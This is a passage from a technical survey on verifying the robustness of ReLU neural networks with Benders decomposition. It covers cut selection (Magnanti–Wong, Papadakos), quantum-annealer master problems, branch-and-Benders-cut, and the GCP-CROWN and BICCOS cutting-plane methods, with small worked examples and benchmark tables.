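The small conflicts lead to a bound on how many unreachable patterns the solver can encounter. Let K be the number of reachable patterns, L the number of hidden layers and P the number of neurons in the widest layer. Then the number of failures is at most

K·L·Σ 2^r·C(P, r), with r from 1 to n + 1,

where C(P, r) is the number of ways to choose r neurons out of P.

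The proof labels each failure with its earliest infeasible layer, the setting of the layers before it, and the conflict found there. The guarded cut prevents the same combination from occurring again. There are L possible layers, and each has at most K possible settings of the earlier layers, because every such setting extends to at least one reachable pattern. The sum counts the ways to choose the conflicting neurons and their states.

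If n is fixed, the sum grows only polynomially in P. If the number of layers is also fixed, K and the total number of iterations are polynomial in P too. For a single hidden layer, the number of iterations grows at most as P^(2n + 1), which is P^9 for four inputs.

The theorem assumes that the solver keeps every cut and that the master problem never returns a pattern that violates one. An exact solver guarantees this, but the quantum-inspired hardware that Li and colleagues intend to use may not. They propose setting high enough penalties for violated cuts or filtering out repeated patterns with conventional software. The theorem also covers only the number of iterations, not the time spent on each master problem.

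The bound has little value for image classifiers because, with 784 pixels, it limits a conflict to 785 neurons, more than many layers contain. It also does not explain the results on the network with eight-neuron layers. The sum for that network is 3,488, but such a layer has only 256 possible settings, so a cut that excluded the whole setting of the infeasible layer would give a better bound. The theorem becomes useful when a layer is wide and the inputs are few. For 64 neurons and four inputs, the sum is about 254 million, while the number of possible settings is 2^64, or about 18 quintillion.

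### The banknote test

Li and colleagues first checked their Benders solver for correctness on a small classifier of two-dimensional points. At each of the ten radii tested, the solver certified the same number of samples as a conventional mixed-integer solver, from all 100 at the smallest radius to 36 at the largest.

The speed test used the network with 24 hidden neurons, trained to detect forged banknotes from four measurements of a photograph. It covered 100 samples and six radii, where the radius is the largest allowed change to each measurement on a scale from 0 to 1. Gurobi solved the master problem. The table gives averages per sample for three of the radii.

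| Radius | Robust samples | Master calls: Farkas | Master calls: conflict | Master calls: both | Seconds: Farkas | Seconds: conflict | Seconds: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93 | 53 | 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.06 | 55 | 483 | 55 | 52 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 1,578 | 230 | 210 | 20.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

All three strategies gave the same verdict on every sample. The conflict cuts reduced the number of master calls by a factor of about seven at the largest radius and about eighteen at the smallest. Adding the Farkas cuts saved a few more calls but took longer overall. That would be worthwhile only if each master call were slow, as it might be on quantum hardware.

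A Farkas cut excludes at least as many patterns as the combinatorial cut from the same certificate, so the difference must come from the choice of certificate. The standard method takes whatever ray the linear programming solver returns, which may involve many neurons. Li and colleagues solve extra linear programs to make the conflict small.

The test doesn't measure optimality cuts, which can settle many reachable patterns at once. When a pattern is reachable and its smallest margin isn't negative, the algorithm removes it with a no-good cut, so it may have to visit every reachable pattern one at a time. This is why K appears in the iteration bound. Guarded conflicts can't help with these patterns because the margin depends on all the hidden layers. The guard would include every neuron, and the result would be the same no-good cut.

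Optimality cuts could also help find adversarial examples. At a radius of 0.12, only 2 of the 100 samples are robust, so almost every run ends when the algorithm finds an input with a negative margin. Most of the 230 master calls therefore come from searching for such an input, not from proving robustness. Without optimality cuts, the master problem has no estimate of the margin and returns any pattern that its cuts allow. With them, it could try the patterns with the lowest bounds first.

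## The cutting loop and the choice of dual solution

In its classical form, Benders decomposition always examines the pattern with the lowest bound next. Each round of the loop has four steps:

1. Solve the master problem to get a lower bound on the smallest margin and a pattern ȳ.
2. Fix ȳ and solve the subproblem.
3. If some input produces ȳ, record v(ȳ). This is the margin at a real input, so the lowest value recorded so far is an upper bound on the smallest margin.
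4. Add an optimality cut, or a feasibility cut if no input produces ȳ, and return to step 1.

The loop ends when the two bounds meet, which must happen after finitely many rounds. The cut from ȳ equals v(ȳ) at ȳ, so if the master problem returns ȳ a second time, its minimum is at least v(ȳ) and the bounds have met. The solver therefore examines each pattern at most once, although there may be 2^k of them.

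The first round has no cuts to guide the choice of pattern, so Franco and colleagues start with every unstable neuron inactive. The pattern that the original input produces is safer because it is certainly reachable.

The table follows the loop on the small network with the loose neuron bounds of ±4, starting from (0, 0).

| Round | Pattern | v(ȳ) | Upper bound | Master's minimum after the new cut |
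|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | −5.5 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Stopping once the sign is known

A verifier can stop before the bounds meet, as soon as the master's minimum is positive or a subproblem's negative value reveals an adversarial example. Franco and colleagues suggest this rule as a future improvement. A solver that caps the dual multipliers should run the network on the input it found, because a capped subproblem can have a negative value even when no input produces the pattern.

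General-purpose solvers often stop when the lower and upper bounds are within a set distance of each other, called the target gap. This rule suits verification badly because verification needs only the sign of the optimal value. If the small network's neuron bounds are ±3, the cuts from (0, 0) and (1, 1) give a lower bound of −0.5 and an upper bound of 0.5. With a target gap of 1, the loop would end there, before the sign is known. With bounds of 0.2 and 3, the loop would keep running even though the positive lower bound already proves robustness.

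Because only the sign of the master's minimum matters, the solver doesn't have to find its exact value. It only needs a pattern for which every cut allows η ≤ 0. Such a pattern is always new, since each reachable pattern already examined has a cut that proves its margin is positive, and feasibility cuts exclude the unreachable ones. If no such pattern exists, the network is robust. The pattern with the lowest bound may be a better place to look for an adversarial example, but finding it takes more computation.

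### Jumps between distant patterns

After one optimality cut, the master problem's next solution is usually as far from ȳ as possible. The simplified cut subtracts a penalty for every neuron that differs from ȳ, so it is lowest at the pattern that switches every neuron with a nonzero penalty. In the table, the loop goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and later from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

In a larger network, the opposite of a reachable pattern is unlikely to be reachable, because one input would have to switch all those neurons at once. The solver then spends its early rounds on feasibility cuts for patterns that have little to do with the inputs near the original one. The lower bound can also stall. In round 3, the new cut settled (1, 0), but the minimum stayed the same because (0, 1) still had a bound of −1.5.

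To discourage jumps, Franco and colleagues add a term that Ruszczyński and Świętanowski proposed for decomposition methods. The master problem minimises

η + ½·‖y − y′‖²,

where y′ is the previous pattern. For binary variables, the squared distance is the number of neurons that changed, known as the Hamming distance. With a single cut, the master now switches a neuron only if this lowers η by more than ½.

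The weight of ½ is in the same units as the margin, so it needs adjusting to the network. Multiplying all class scores by 10 leaves the network's decisions unchanged but makes the extra term ten times weaker relative to the margin.

More seriously, the master's η is no longer a lower bound on the margin. Suppose the only cut has v(ȳ) = 0.5 and lowers η by 0.3 for each of ten neurons switched. The ordinary master problem switches all ten and gives η = −2.5. The extra term adds 0.5 to the objective for each switch, so the modified master stays at ȳ with η = 0.5. This positive value does not prove that the margin is positive for the other patterns. Before declaring the network robust, the solver has to solve the master problem once more without the extra term. Franco and colleagues' published algorithm omits this step and applies its stopping test to the η of the modified master problem.

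### Several dual solutions for one pattern

The number of rounds also depends on which dual solution the solver returns. A linear program can have many optimal dual solutions. All of their cuts equal v(ȳ) at ȳ, but they can differ widely at other patterns.

Every ReLU subproblem with an unstable neuron has some of this freedom. If a neuron is inactive in ȳ, raising the multipliers of h_j ≥ 0 and h_j ≤ u_j·y_j by the same amount t keeps them dual-feasible, because the two changes cancel on the left-hand side. The cut gains the term −t·u_j·y_j, which is zero at ȳ, so the dual solution is still optimal. However, the penalty for switching the neuron on grows by t·u_j for no benefit. For an active neuron, the constraints h_j ≥ a_j and h_j ≤ a_j + |l_j|·(1 − y_j) allow the same change.

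The simplex method avoids this waste because it returns a corner of the dual-feasible set, where two constraints with opposite left-hand sides can't both have positive multipliers. An interior-point method may stop away from a corner and return inflated penalties. The solver can repair the resulting cut by subtracting the smaller of the two multipliers from both.

Different corners can also give cuts of unequal strength. In the small network with the exact bounds of ±2, the smallest margin for (1, 0) occurs at the input (1, 1), where a1 = 2. Both h1 ≤ 2·y1 and h1 ≤ a1 + 2·(1 − y1) then limit h1 to 2, so the dual can use either one. With μ1 = 1 the cut is

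η ≥ 0.5 − 2·(1 − y1) − 2·y2,

and with λ1 = 1 it is

η ≥ 2.5 − 2·y1 − 2·y2.

| Pattern (y1, y2) | Cut with μ1 = 1 | Cut with λ1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| (0, 1) | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | −1.5 | 2.5 |

One cut dominates another if it is at least as high at every pattern and higher at one or more. A cut is Pareto-optimal if no other cut dominates it. Here the cut with λ1 = 1 dominates the cut with μ1 = 1, which is the simplified cut that sets λ_j to zero for every active neuron. The simplified cut is easy to read and always available for a reachable pattern, but it isn't always the strongest.

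### Choosing a cut at an interior point

Franco and colleagues describe a method that Magnanti and Wong published in 1981 for finding a Pareto-optimal cut. It solves two linear programs per round. The first finds v(ȳ). Among the dual solutions whose cuts equal v(ȳ) at ȳ, the second finds the one whose cut is highest at a chosen core point.

A core point is any point in the relative interior of the convex hull of the allowed patterns. If the master problem allows every 0/1 pattern, the hull is the unit cube, and any point with all coordinates strictly between 0 and 1 is a core point.

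The method works because a core point is a weighted average of all the allowed patterns, with a positive weight on each. A cut is linear, so its value at the core point is the same weighted average of its values at the patterns. If another cut dominated the chosen one, it would have a higher value at the core point. It would also equal v(ȳ) at ȳ, since no valid cut can be higher there, so the second linear program would have returned it instead.

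At the core point (0.5, 0.5), the cut with μ1 = 1 has the value −1.5 and the cut with λ1 = 1 has the value 0.5, so the method picks the better one.

The choice matters even more once the subproblem includes the stronger ReLU inequalities h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. With big-M constraints alone, the pattern (1, 1) gives the steep cut

η ≥ 0.5 − 2·(1 − y1) − 2·(1 − y2).

With the stronger inequalities, there is another optimal dual solution that uses only those two inequalities and gives the flat cut η ≥ 0.5. Both cuts equal 0.5 at (1, 1), so an ordinary linear programming solver could return either. At (0.5, 0.5), the steep cut equals −1.5 and the flat cut equals 0.5, so the Magnanti–Wong method selects the flat cut, which proves robustness for all four patterns at once. If a solver returned the steep cut, the stronger inequalities would not help in that round.

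#### Finding a core point

Finding a good core point can be easy in ReLU verification, although Franco and colleagues regard it as the main obstacle to using the method. The subproblem must be feasible at the core point, because otherwise the second linear program may be unbounded. If the neuron bounds come from interval arithmetic, setting every binary to ½ always gives a feasible subproblem. One feasible solution has each input at the middle of its range and the output of each unstable neuron at u_j/2. Layer by layer, every pre-activation then lies at the middle of its interval, (l_j + u_j)/2, and all four big-M constraints hold.

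This argument can fail in deeper layers if the verifier has tightened the bounds. Feasibility cuts can also shrink the set of allowed patterns. For example, after the cut y1 + y2 ≥ 1, the point (0.5, 0.5) is no longer a core point because it lies on the edge of the hull.

#### Papadakos's version

Papadakos later simplified the second linear program by dropping the condition that the cut equal v(ȳ) at ȳ, which leaves only the subproblem's dual to solve at the core point. By the same averaging argument, the resulting cut is Pareto-optimal.

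The reference point doesn't have to start as a core point. Franco and colleagues start it at all zeros and, in each round, average it with the master's latest pattern. A neuron's coordinate stays at zero until the master first activates that neuron, so the point may take many rounds to reach the interior.

A cut chosen this way may be weak at the pattern the solver has just examined. On the small network with bounds of ±2, the first reference point is (0, 0), which gives η ≥ 2.5 − 2·y1 − 2·y2. The master problem then returns (1, 1), and the reference point moves to (0.5, 0.5). The best cut at that point is the one the master already has, so the master returns (1, 1) again. At the next reference point, (0.75, 0.75), the cuts from (0, 0) and (1, 1) tie. The cut from (1, 1) is certain to be chosen only when the reference point reaches (0.875, 0.875), so the loop may take four rounds, while the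 classical version takes two. Also adding the current pattern's cut would prevent the delay, but the master problem would grow faster.

### Evidence from stochastic programming

Recent evidence on the choice of dual solution comes from multistage stochastic integer programs, in which a planner makes decisions in stages without knowing what later stages will bring. The solver uses cuts to approximate the future cost of each decision. Bansal and Küçükyavuz (2026), in *Normalization of ReLU Dual for Cut Generation in Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs*, study one kind of dual for these programs. The ReLU dual uses the ReLU function to measure how far a decision lies above or below the current one, and doesn't involve neural networks.

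They point out that multiple optimal solutions are a problem for all the usual ways of generating cuts from a dual. The integer L-shaped cut is an extreme example. It gives the exact cost at one 0/1 decision and only a trivial bound at the others, much as a no-good cut excludes only one pattern. Bansal and Küçükyavuz had already shown that its coefficients are an optimal solution of a standard dual, so a solver can solve the dual to optimality and still obtain a nearly useless cut.

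Bansal and Küçükyavuz compare two remedies, regularisation and normalisation. Regularisation follows Magnanti and Wong in using a core point to choose among the optimal dual solutions. Normalisation limits a weighted sum of the multipliers, and the weights determine which cut the solver obtains. Bansal and Küçükyavuz prove that normalisation can produce every cut that regularisation can, and some that it cannot.

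The extra freedom includes cuts that aren't exact at the current point, and these can be useful. One of their examples has a single decision x between 0 and 4, with the current point at x = 1. Two of the available cuts bound the cost from below by 3 − |x − 1| and 1 + |x − 1|. The first is exact at x = 1, where it gives a bound of 3 and the second gives only 1. But the second is much better at x = 4, where it gives 4 and the first gives 0.

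In their experiments, normalisation consistently gave stronger cuts and reduced solution times on the harder problems. Bansal and Küçükyavuz (2026) have since released *SDDmiP.jl*, which offers both remedies. It can also alternate between types of cut, using a quickly computed Benders cut when that rules out the current point and a cut that takes longer to compute only when it doesn't.

These results support choosing cuts deliberately in verification too, but the time savings may not carry over. In stochastic programs of this kind, the subproblems can contain integer variables, which makes their duals slow to solve. A verifier's subproblem is only a linear program, so solving a second one each round may roughly double the time spent on subproblems. The extra time is worthwhile if the master problem takes most of the time or if the better cut saves many rounds.

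### The first tests on ReLU networks

In 2022, Franco and colleagues tested their Benders verifier on two digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The networks also had ReLUs on their ten outputs, so the master problem had at most 50 binary variables for neurons. One network was trained normally and classified 95.62% of unaltered images correctly. The other was trained on adversarial examples and classified 86.73% correctly.

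In the main test, the commercial solver CPLEX solved both the master problem and the subproblem on a conventional computer. The loop used Papadakos's cuts and the Hamming term, with at most 500 iterations and a target gap of 1. Franco and colleagues compared it with an exact mixed-integer solver and with the linear relaxation, using the first 100 test images and interval-arithmetic bounds for all three methods. The table shows the share of images each method certified and its average time in seconds for the two largest radii.

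| Network | Radius | Exact | Benders | Relaxation | Exact (s) | Benders (s) | Relaxation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4/255 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 1.04 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 80% | 73% | 24% | 0.14 | 9.39 | 0.006 |
| Adversarially trained | 4/255 | 88% | 85% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.005 |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 81% | 81% | 61% | 0.13 | 1.10 | 0.006 |

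At radii up to 4/255, the Benders loop certified as many images as the relaxation but took far longer. It helped only at 8/255. On the ordinary network it certified 49 more images than the relaxation, but the exact solver certified 56 more and was 67 times faster than Benders.

The iteration limit and the target gap probably explain why Benders certified fewer images than the exact solver, since the classical loop would eventually reach the same answer. Franco and colleagues expected their method to be slower than both alternatives and presented it as a proof of concept.

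They also ran the algorithm without the Papadakos cuts and the Hamming term, which made it similar to the earlier hybrid method by Chang and colleagues. On the adversarially trained network, the two additions clearly reduced the number of iterations and the running time, especially at larger radii, and the final bounds stayed close to the exact values. Because they added both at once, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better cuts.

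The later banknote test by Li and colleagues compared Benders solvers only with one another, so neither study shows a Benders loop beating an ordinary mixed-integer solver on the same verification problem.

### A master problem for quantum hardware

Both groups were interested in Benders decomposition because of unconventional hardware. A quantum annealer searches for the minimum of a quadratic function of binary variables without constraints, a format called quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO). The full verification problem fits this format badly because every pixel and neuron value is continuous and must be encoded as a string of binary digits.

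Li and colleagues ran the whole problem for a small classifier of iris flowers on a coherent Ising machine, an optical device for QUBO problems. The ReLU version needed 198 to 338 binary variables on average, depending on the radius. The machine found the same vulnerable samples as Gurobi but took 1.8 to 12 milliseconds, while Gurobi solved the original mixed-integer programs in 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds.

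Benders decomposition suits the format better, because a conventional computer handles the inputs and neuron values. But the master problem's cuts are constraints, and a QUBO problem can't have any. Franco and colleagues therefore turn each cut into a squared penalty,

(cut value − η + a)²,

where the slack a is a non-negative number that makes up the difference when η is above the cut. Both η and the slack of every cut need their own binary digits.

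#### What each cut costs in qubits

Each binary variable takes at least one qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. Let e be a cut's constant when it is written as a constant plus one coefficient per binary, and let S be the sum of the absolute values of those coefficients. If η̄ is the largest value that η can take and ω is the resolution, the slack needs at least

log₂((|e| + η̄ + S)/ω + 1)

qubits, rounded up.

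A steep cut therefore needs more qubits than a flat one. Suppose the resolution is 0.1 and η has six qubits, so its maximum is 3.1. The flat cut η ≥ 0.5 needs six qubits for its slack. The steep cut from (1, 1) needs seven, or eight if the neuron bounds are ±4. A master problem with the cuts from (0, 0) and (1, 1) needs 22 qubits: two for the neurons, six for η and seven for each cut. Choosing strong cuts saves a few qubits per cut, but avoiding extra rounds saves more because every new cut adds another slack variable.

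#### Results on quantum machines

The D-Wave annealer that Franco and colleagues used had 5,760 qubits, but each connects directly to only about 15 others, so the machine can hold at most 177 variables if all of them interact. With a limit of 15 rounds, the basic algorithm's master problem for the ordinary network at radius 8/255 needed 179 qubits on average. The improved algorithm needed 93, but it also kept at most five cuts at a time, which probably accounts for most of the reduction.

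Franco and colleagues counted a result as correct if the reported margin was no higher than the exact minimum. The annealer was correct in 61% to 74% of cases at radius 1/255, depending on the network and version, but in only 4% to 13% at 8/255. They attribute the decline at larger radii to the limit on rounds. Simulated annealing on a conventional computer was correct in 83% to 96% of cases at the smallest radius, so the annealer's hardware probably caused some of the errors.

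They also tried a 65-qubit IBM computer on a single image at the smallest radius. The master problem started with about 28 qubits and needed 13 more each round, so two more rounds nearly filled the machine, and the loop didn't converge. D-Wave's hybrid service, which combines an annealer with conventional computing, came close to the optimum within six rounds on all ten images tested.

Even a larger annealer would return patterns with low values without proving that no lower value exists. If one of its patterns leads to an adversarial example, the verifier can check the example by running the network. But proving robustness requires showing that every pattern has a positive bound, and a conventional solver has to do that.

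The growing number of slack variables led the same group to Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition. *Efficient MILP Decomposition in Quantum Computing for ReLU Network Robustness* (Franco, Wollschläger et al., 2023) shows that it needs a constant number of qubits, while Benders decomposition needs exponentially many in the worst case. Each round of Dantzig–Wolfe changes the objective of the binary problem instead of adding constraints, so the problem stays the same size. On ReLU networks, it used up to 90% fewer qubits than existing methods.

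Work on quantum Benders solvers has continued outside verification. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Solver Using Benders Decomposition Assisted by Neutral Atom* (2024) uses a neutral-atom processor. López Baños, Lobe and colleagues (2026), in *Performance enhancing of hybrid quantum-classical Benders algorithm for MILP optimazation*, propose further improvements that don't depend on the type of hardware, but report that quantum annealers are still too small to give practical speed-ups.

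## Adding cuts inside one branch-and-bound tree

The classical loop solves a new master problem in every round, although each one differs from the last by a single cut, so the solver repeats most of its search. *Deepest Cuts for Benders Decomposition* (2021) points out that the loop is also wasteful because each round sends only the master's optimal pattern to the subproblem. The search also passes through other patterns and fractional points that could have produced useful cuts.

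Branch-and-Benders-cut uses a single search tree instead. The solver starts branch-and-bound on a master problem with few or no cuts and adds cuts during the search.

### Lazy constraints

At each node, the solver computes a solution to the linear relaxation of the master problem. If the solution is fractional, the solver branches. If every binary is 0 or 1, the solution is a candidate with a pattern ȳ and a value η̄. The master problem still lacks most of its cuts, so η̄ may be far too low, and the solver must check the candidate before accepting it.

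When the solver finds a candidate (ȳ, η̄), it solves the subproblem at ȳ. If v(ȳ) is higher than η̄, the candidate violates the optimality cut from ȳ, so the solver adds that cut and continues from the same node. If no input produces ȳ, it adds a feasibility cut. Constraints that a solver checks only when a candidate appears are called lazy constraints.

Separation is the search for a cut that a given point violates. For optimality cuts it takes one linear program, because no cut can be higher than v(ȳ) at ȳ. One violated cut is enough to reject a candidate, so *Optimization Techniques for Solving the Minimum Red–Blue Separating Set Problem* (2026) limits the number of cuts per check, which keeps the master problem small without affecting correctness.

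In the small network, suppose the master problem starts with only the cut from (0, 0), η ≥ 2.5 − 2·(y1 + y2). Its relaxation is minimized at (1, 1), where η = −1.5. This point is a candidate, so the solver checks it, finds v(1, 1) = 0.5 and adds the cut η ≥ −3.5 + 2·(y1 + y2). The relaxed minimum is now −0.5, at fractional points where y1 + y2 = 1.5, so the solver has to branch.

| Node | Lowest η |
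|---|---|
| Root, with both cuts | −0.5 |
| y1 = 0 | 0.5 |
| y1 = 1 | −0.5 |
| y1 = 1, y2 = 0 | 0.5 |
| y1 = 1, y2 = 1 | 0.5 |

Branch-and-bound on the full program visits the same five nodes and gives the same bounds. By the equivalence with the linear relaxation, the cuts at any node can't give a higher bound than the full program's relaxation with the same binaries fixed. The Benders tree therefore reduces the work per node, but it doesn't reduce the number of nodes unless the solver also rounds the cuts. Here each node needs a linear program in only three variables.

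### Cuts at fractional points

Fractional points can also produce cuts, because the subproblem defines v(y) there. These cuts are optional because the solver can always branch on a fractional point instead of cutting it off, whereas it needs the lazy constraints to reject false candidates.

Results from other applications differ. *Approximate Resolution of Stochastic Choice-based Discrete Planning* (2024) reports that fractional cuts can significantly improve performance, but it had to reformulate the subproblem because the original dual was slow to solve at fractional points. In preliminary experiments for *Benders decomposition for Network Design Covering Problems* (2020), adding cuts only at integral points was more efficient. *Benders decomposition for congested partial set covering location with uncertain demand* (2024) separates fractional points at the root but only integral ones elsewhere.

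Generating cuts from fractional solutions at the root, but not at every node, also suits ReLU verification. Each subproblem contains all the network's inputs and neuron values, so solving one takes about as long as solving the full program's relaxation. Solving one at every fractional node would lose the advantage of the small master problem. Cuts generated at the root remain available for the whole search, so the time spent on them is easier to justify, although they can't raise the bound above that of the linear relaxation.

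### Cut pools and inactive cuts

Every cut makes the linear programs at later nodes larger, and most cuts matter only in some parts of the tree. Solvers therefore keep a pool of cuts outside the linear program. Before solving a new subproblem, the solver can check whether the current point violates a cut from the pool. Checking a cut takes one multiplication and one addition per binary variable, far less computation than solving a linear program.

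A cut is inactive if the current solution satisfies it as a strict inequality. The solver can remove it from the linear program without changing the current bound. *A revisited branch-and-cut algorithm for large-scale orienteering problems* (2020) checks for removable constraints after each separation step. A Benders solver should keep a removed cut in the pool, because a later candidate may violate it and the solver would otherwise have to solve the same subproblem again.

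The solver also needs a rule for when to look for new cuts. *An extended version of the Ordered Median Tree Location Problem* (2022) lists several options: at every feasible node, only at nodes where the lower bound has improved by more than a set amount, or only when the search finds a new best solution. The last rule is of little use in verification, because the search ends at the first input with a negative margin.

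### Local and global validity

Branching also tightens the neuron bounds, because fixing one neuron's state restricts the inputs and so narrows the range of other neurons. Tighter bounds shrink the penalties in a cut, which makes the cut stronger. But the stronger cut is locally valid, meaning that it holds only in the subtree where the solver fixed that state, while a globally valid cut holds for every pattern.

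Take the small network with x1 restricted to between 0.5 and 1, so that both pre-activations range from −0.5 to 2. In the branch with y1 = 0, x1 + x2 is at most 0, so x2 is at most −x1. Then

a2 = x1 − x2 ≥ 2·x1 ≥ 1.

The second neuron is unstable at the root but always active in this branch, so it no longer needs a binary variable or a penalty. Its output is at most 2 and the first neuron's output is 0, which gives the local cut η ≥ 0.5. The earlier cut from (1, 1),

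η ≥ 0.5 − 0.5·(1 − y1) − 0.5·(1 − y2),

also improves. Its second penalty disappears in this branch, and its lowest value there rises from −0.5 to 0.

The derivation of η ≥ 0.5 assumes y1 = 0, so the solver can't use it elsewhere, although the bound happens to be true for the other patterns of this network too. By contrast, in the unrestricted network, the branch with both neurons inactive has the local cut η ≥ 2.5, which is false for the other three patterns.

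To make the cut global, the solver replaces the assumption h1 = 0 with the constraint h1 ≤ 2·y1, which holds everywhere. It also uses the global bound h2 ≤ 2. The result is

η ≥ 0.5 − 2·y1.

This equals the local bound when y1 = 0 and falls to −1.5 when y1 = 1. The coefficient 2 is the dual multiplier of the branch's restriction y1 ≤ 0. A node's dual solution therefore gives a global cut if the solver turns the multipliers of the node's branching restrictions into penalties and uses global neuron bounds throughout. Fang and colleagues also derive cuts at individual nodes and then extend them to the whole tree, a step they call lifting.

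A solver can reduce the penalty if it already has a global lower bound. The linear relaxation of the restricted network gives η ≥ 0.1, so the penalty only has to cover the difference between 0.5 and 0.1:

η ≥ 0.5 − 0.4·y1.

This cut holds for both values of y1 but not necessarily between them, so unlike the first version, it isn't redundant in the relaxation. At the input (1, 0), for example, the relaxation allows y1 = 0.6 and η = 0.1, but the cut requires η ≥ 0.26. The bound of 0.1 already proves robustness here, but the same step works when the relaxation's bound is negative.

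Global cuts are also easier to store because all nodes can share one list, while local cuts require a separate record for each subtree. This matters especially for verifiers that process thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

### How GCP-CROWN uses cuts

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, handles cuts with GCP-CROWN, the 2022 bound-propagation method from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. A cut can contain binary variables and neurons' pre-activations and outputs, even from different layers.

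Bound propagation works backwards from the margin and chooses dual-feasible multipliers layer by layer, without a linear programming solver. For an unstable neuron that lowers the margin, it splits a fixed total between λ_j and μ_j. Without cuts, the best split satisfies

λ_j·u_j = μ_j·|l_j|,

which makes the terms in y_j cancel. This is why ordinary bound propagation can ignore the binaries.

GCP-CROWN gives each cut its own non-negative multiplier, β. If a cut on the binaries has the form Σ q_j·y_j ≤ d, the best split becomes

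λ_j·u_j − μ_j·|l_j| = β·q_j,

as long as neither multiplier has to be negative. The terms in y_j no longer cancel by themselves, and the cut bounds what remains at a cost of β·d. Gradient ascent then adjusts β together with the method's other parameters to raise the bound, all on the graphics processor.

The small network shows the effect. Rounding its optimality cut from (1, 1) gave y1 + y2 ≤ 1 for every pattern with a margin of zero or less. Adding this inequality to bound propagation gives the following bounds:

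| β | λ1 = λ2 | μ1 = μ2 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 2, the bound is positive, so the network is robust. Before rounding, the inequality was y1 + y2 ≤ 1.75, which gives a bound of −0.5 − 0.25·β. Any positive β lowers this bound, so gradient ascent leaves β at zero.

#### What solver-generated cuts added

GCP-CROWN generated its cuts with the commercial solver CPLEX, with branching switched off. CPLEX ran on the CPU while bound propagation ran on the GPU, and the verifier added new cuts as they arrived. All the cuts came from the root, so they were valid in every subtree. The verifier also processed the easiest subproblems first, leaving the hard ones until stronger cuts were available.

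One test compared the method with β-CROWN, which is the same method without cuts. It covered three image classifiers, with 100 problems each and a one-hour limit per problem.

| Network | Seconds without cuts | Seconds with cuts | Branches without cuts | Branches with cuts | Unsolved without cuts | Unsolved with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118 | 4.1 | 208,018 | 2,581 | 3 | 0 |
| Wide | 78 | 3.0 | 116,913 | 2,095 | 2 | 0 |
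| Deep | 5.7 | 3.9 | 41 | 111 | 0 | 0 |

The average times exaggerate the typical speed-up because each unsolved problem counts as 3,600 seconds. Three such problems account for 108 seconds of the base network's 118-second average. The cuts helped most on the few hardest problems. On a harder benchmark from the 2021 verification competition, GCP-CROWN verified 23 of 30 problems, compared with 11 for the competition version of α,β-CROWN.

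### Cuts from verified subproblems

CPLEX is too slow for large networks and may not return any cuts before time runs out. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* therefore obtains cuts from the search itself, with a method called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has proved a positive margin for a subproblem in which it fixed the neurons in a set S⁺ as active and those in S⁻ as inactive. No input with a margin of zero or less can have all these states at once, so the verifier can add

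Σ_{j in S⁺} y_j − Σ_{j in S⁻} y_j ≤ |S⁺| − 1,

where |S⁺| is the number of neurons in S⁺. In terms of changed neurons, this is Σ d_j ≥ 1, a no-good cut for a partial assignment. For example, if the verifier has finished the subproblem where neurons 1 and 3 are inactive, the cut is y1 + y3 ≥ 1.

Without further work, such a cut is useless in the tree that produced it. Any other unfinished node split from the verified one at a branching step that fixed the same neuron to opposite states in the two branches. The cut counts that neuron as changed, so the unfinished node already satisfies it.

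#### Dropping neuron states

BICCOS makes the cut useful by removing states that may be unnecessary for the proof. It scores each state by how much the lower bound rose when the verifier fixed that state. Among the states with a multiplier of zero, it drops those with low scores and recomputes the bound with the rest. If the bound is still high enough to verify the subproblem, the shorter list gives a stronger cut, which can affect other parts of the tree. In the experiments, the verifier tried this once per subproblem, with a drop setting of 50%, and only during the first 40 iterations.

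The second bound calculation is necessary even for states with a multiplier of zero. The multiplier measures only the effect of the sign condition, such as a_j ≥ 0. Fixing a neuron's state also replaces its relaxed ReLU with an exact linear function, so dropping a state with a zero multiplier can still lower the bound.

A global optimality cut from the same node could sometimes avoid the second calculation. Suppose the verifier fixed three neurons and obtained a bound of 2, with penalties of 3, 0.8 and 0.7 for changing them. The last two penalties add up to 1.5, so changing only those two neurons would leave the margin positive. Any counterexample must therefore change the first neuron, and the cut needs only that neuron's state. With loose neuron bounds, the penalties could be too large for this test, while recomputing the bound might still succeed.

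#### Several trees at once

Inferred cuts are also useful in a tree that branches on different neurons. Before the main search, BICCOS can grow several shallow trees with different branching choices and share the cuts among them. It then continues with the tree it expanded most often.

In the small network, a tree that starts with the first neuron verifies the branch y1 = 0 and gives the cut y1 ≥ 1. A tree that starts with the second neuron verifies the branch y2 = 0 and gives y2 ≥ 1. Together, the cuts leave only the pattern (1, 1), whose bound is 0.5. Including the root, this takes four bound calculations instead of five.

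During the main search, BICCOS explores the tree breadth-first, because subproblems near the root have few fixed states and give cuts with few variables. It also combines cuts where possible. For example, y1 + y2 ≤ 1 and y1 − y2 ≤ 0 add up to 2·y1 ≤ 1, which rounds down to y1 ≤ 0.

All subproblems share the same list of cuts. The original GCP-CROWN could not handle cuts containing binaries that branching had already fixed, and rewriting the cuts for each subproblem would have been slow. BICCOS extends the bound calculation to treat fixed binaries as constants without changing the cuts.

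#### Results with and without cuts

The table shows the percentage of problems verified with different kinds of cuts. The automatic version chooses whether to add solver-generated cuts and multi-tree search, depending on the network and the problem.

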